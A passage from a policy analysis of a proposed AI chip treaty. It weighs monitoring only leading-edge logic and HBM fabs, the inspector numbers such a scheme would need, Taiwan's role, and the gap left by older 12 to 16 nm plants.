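If a volume threshold would exempt almost no plants, negotiators could leave it out. They could monitor every plant that makes logic at 7 nm or newer or any HBM, whatever its size, and exempt all others from declaration and inspection.

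The list would be short. Scher and Thiergart estimate that fewer than 20 fabs make cutting-edge AI chips. About 30 can make logic chips at 7 nm or newer, including those that mainly serve phone makers, and three companies dominate HBM. If those companies and any newcomers have 15 HBM plants in total, the rule would cover about 45 plants and exempt nearly 1,300. The American nuclear regulator keeps two resident inspectors at every commercial power plant. At that ratio, 45 chip plants would need about 90 inspectors, who could watch production all year instead of visiting for a few days.

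Companies would also have fewer ways to work around the rule. With no volume threshold, they could not avoid it by splitting a plant into smaller ones. Fabs would not have to prove that their chips were harmless, and governments with only older plants would have no forms to file. The notes on If Anyone Builds It recommend a similar starting point, monitoring HBM, logic dies and later steps such as packaging and testing. They also recommend monitoring EUV machines, which only the Dutch company ASML makes.

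Such a rule would depend heavily on a few governments, especially those of Taiwan and South Korea. Taiwan produces most of the world's AI processors but could not easily sign a treaty, since most states do not recognise it as a country. Scher and colleagues suggest copying its nuclear arrangement, under which it accepts IAEA inspections through an agreement with the agency and the United States. A system that covered more plants in more countries would need Taiwan's cooperation just as much, because covering those plants would not make up for leaving out the largest producer.

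The main weakness is that 12 to 16 nm plants like Fab 8 would be exempt, although each could in theory supply more than a million H100-equivalents a year. Most chips designed for such a plant would need a lot of HBM, so monitoring the memory makers would probably reveal a large programme. It would not reveal one based on chips like Groq's, which need no HBM. Those chips are meant for running models, so the gap is probably tolerable for a treaty that limits only training, and only for a few years.

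It matters more for a treaty meant to last for decades, as the draft agreement is. A government that wanted a way out would have time to develop better chips for older processes and build the plants to make them. Scher and Thiergart similarly note that tracking the supply chain works only while no other way of making AI chips is practical.

Negotiators could cover most of this gap without bringing back the full set of tiers. They could limit routine inspections to leading-edge and HBM plants, and ask 10 to 28 nm logic fabs and ordinary DRAM makers to file one baseline report and give notice of new tools. A car-chip fab would then file a single form and would not be contacted again until it ordered equipment it did not need for car chips.
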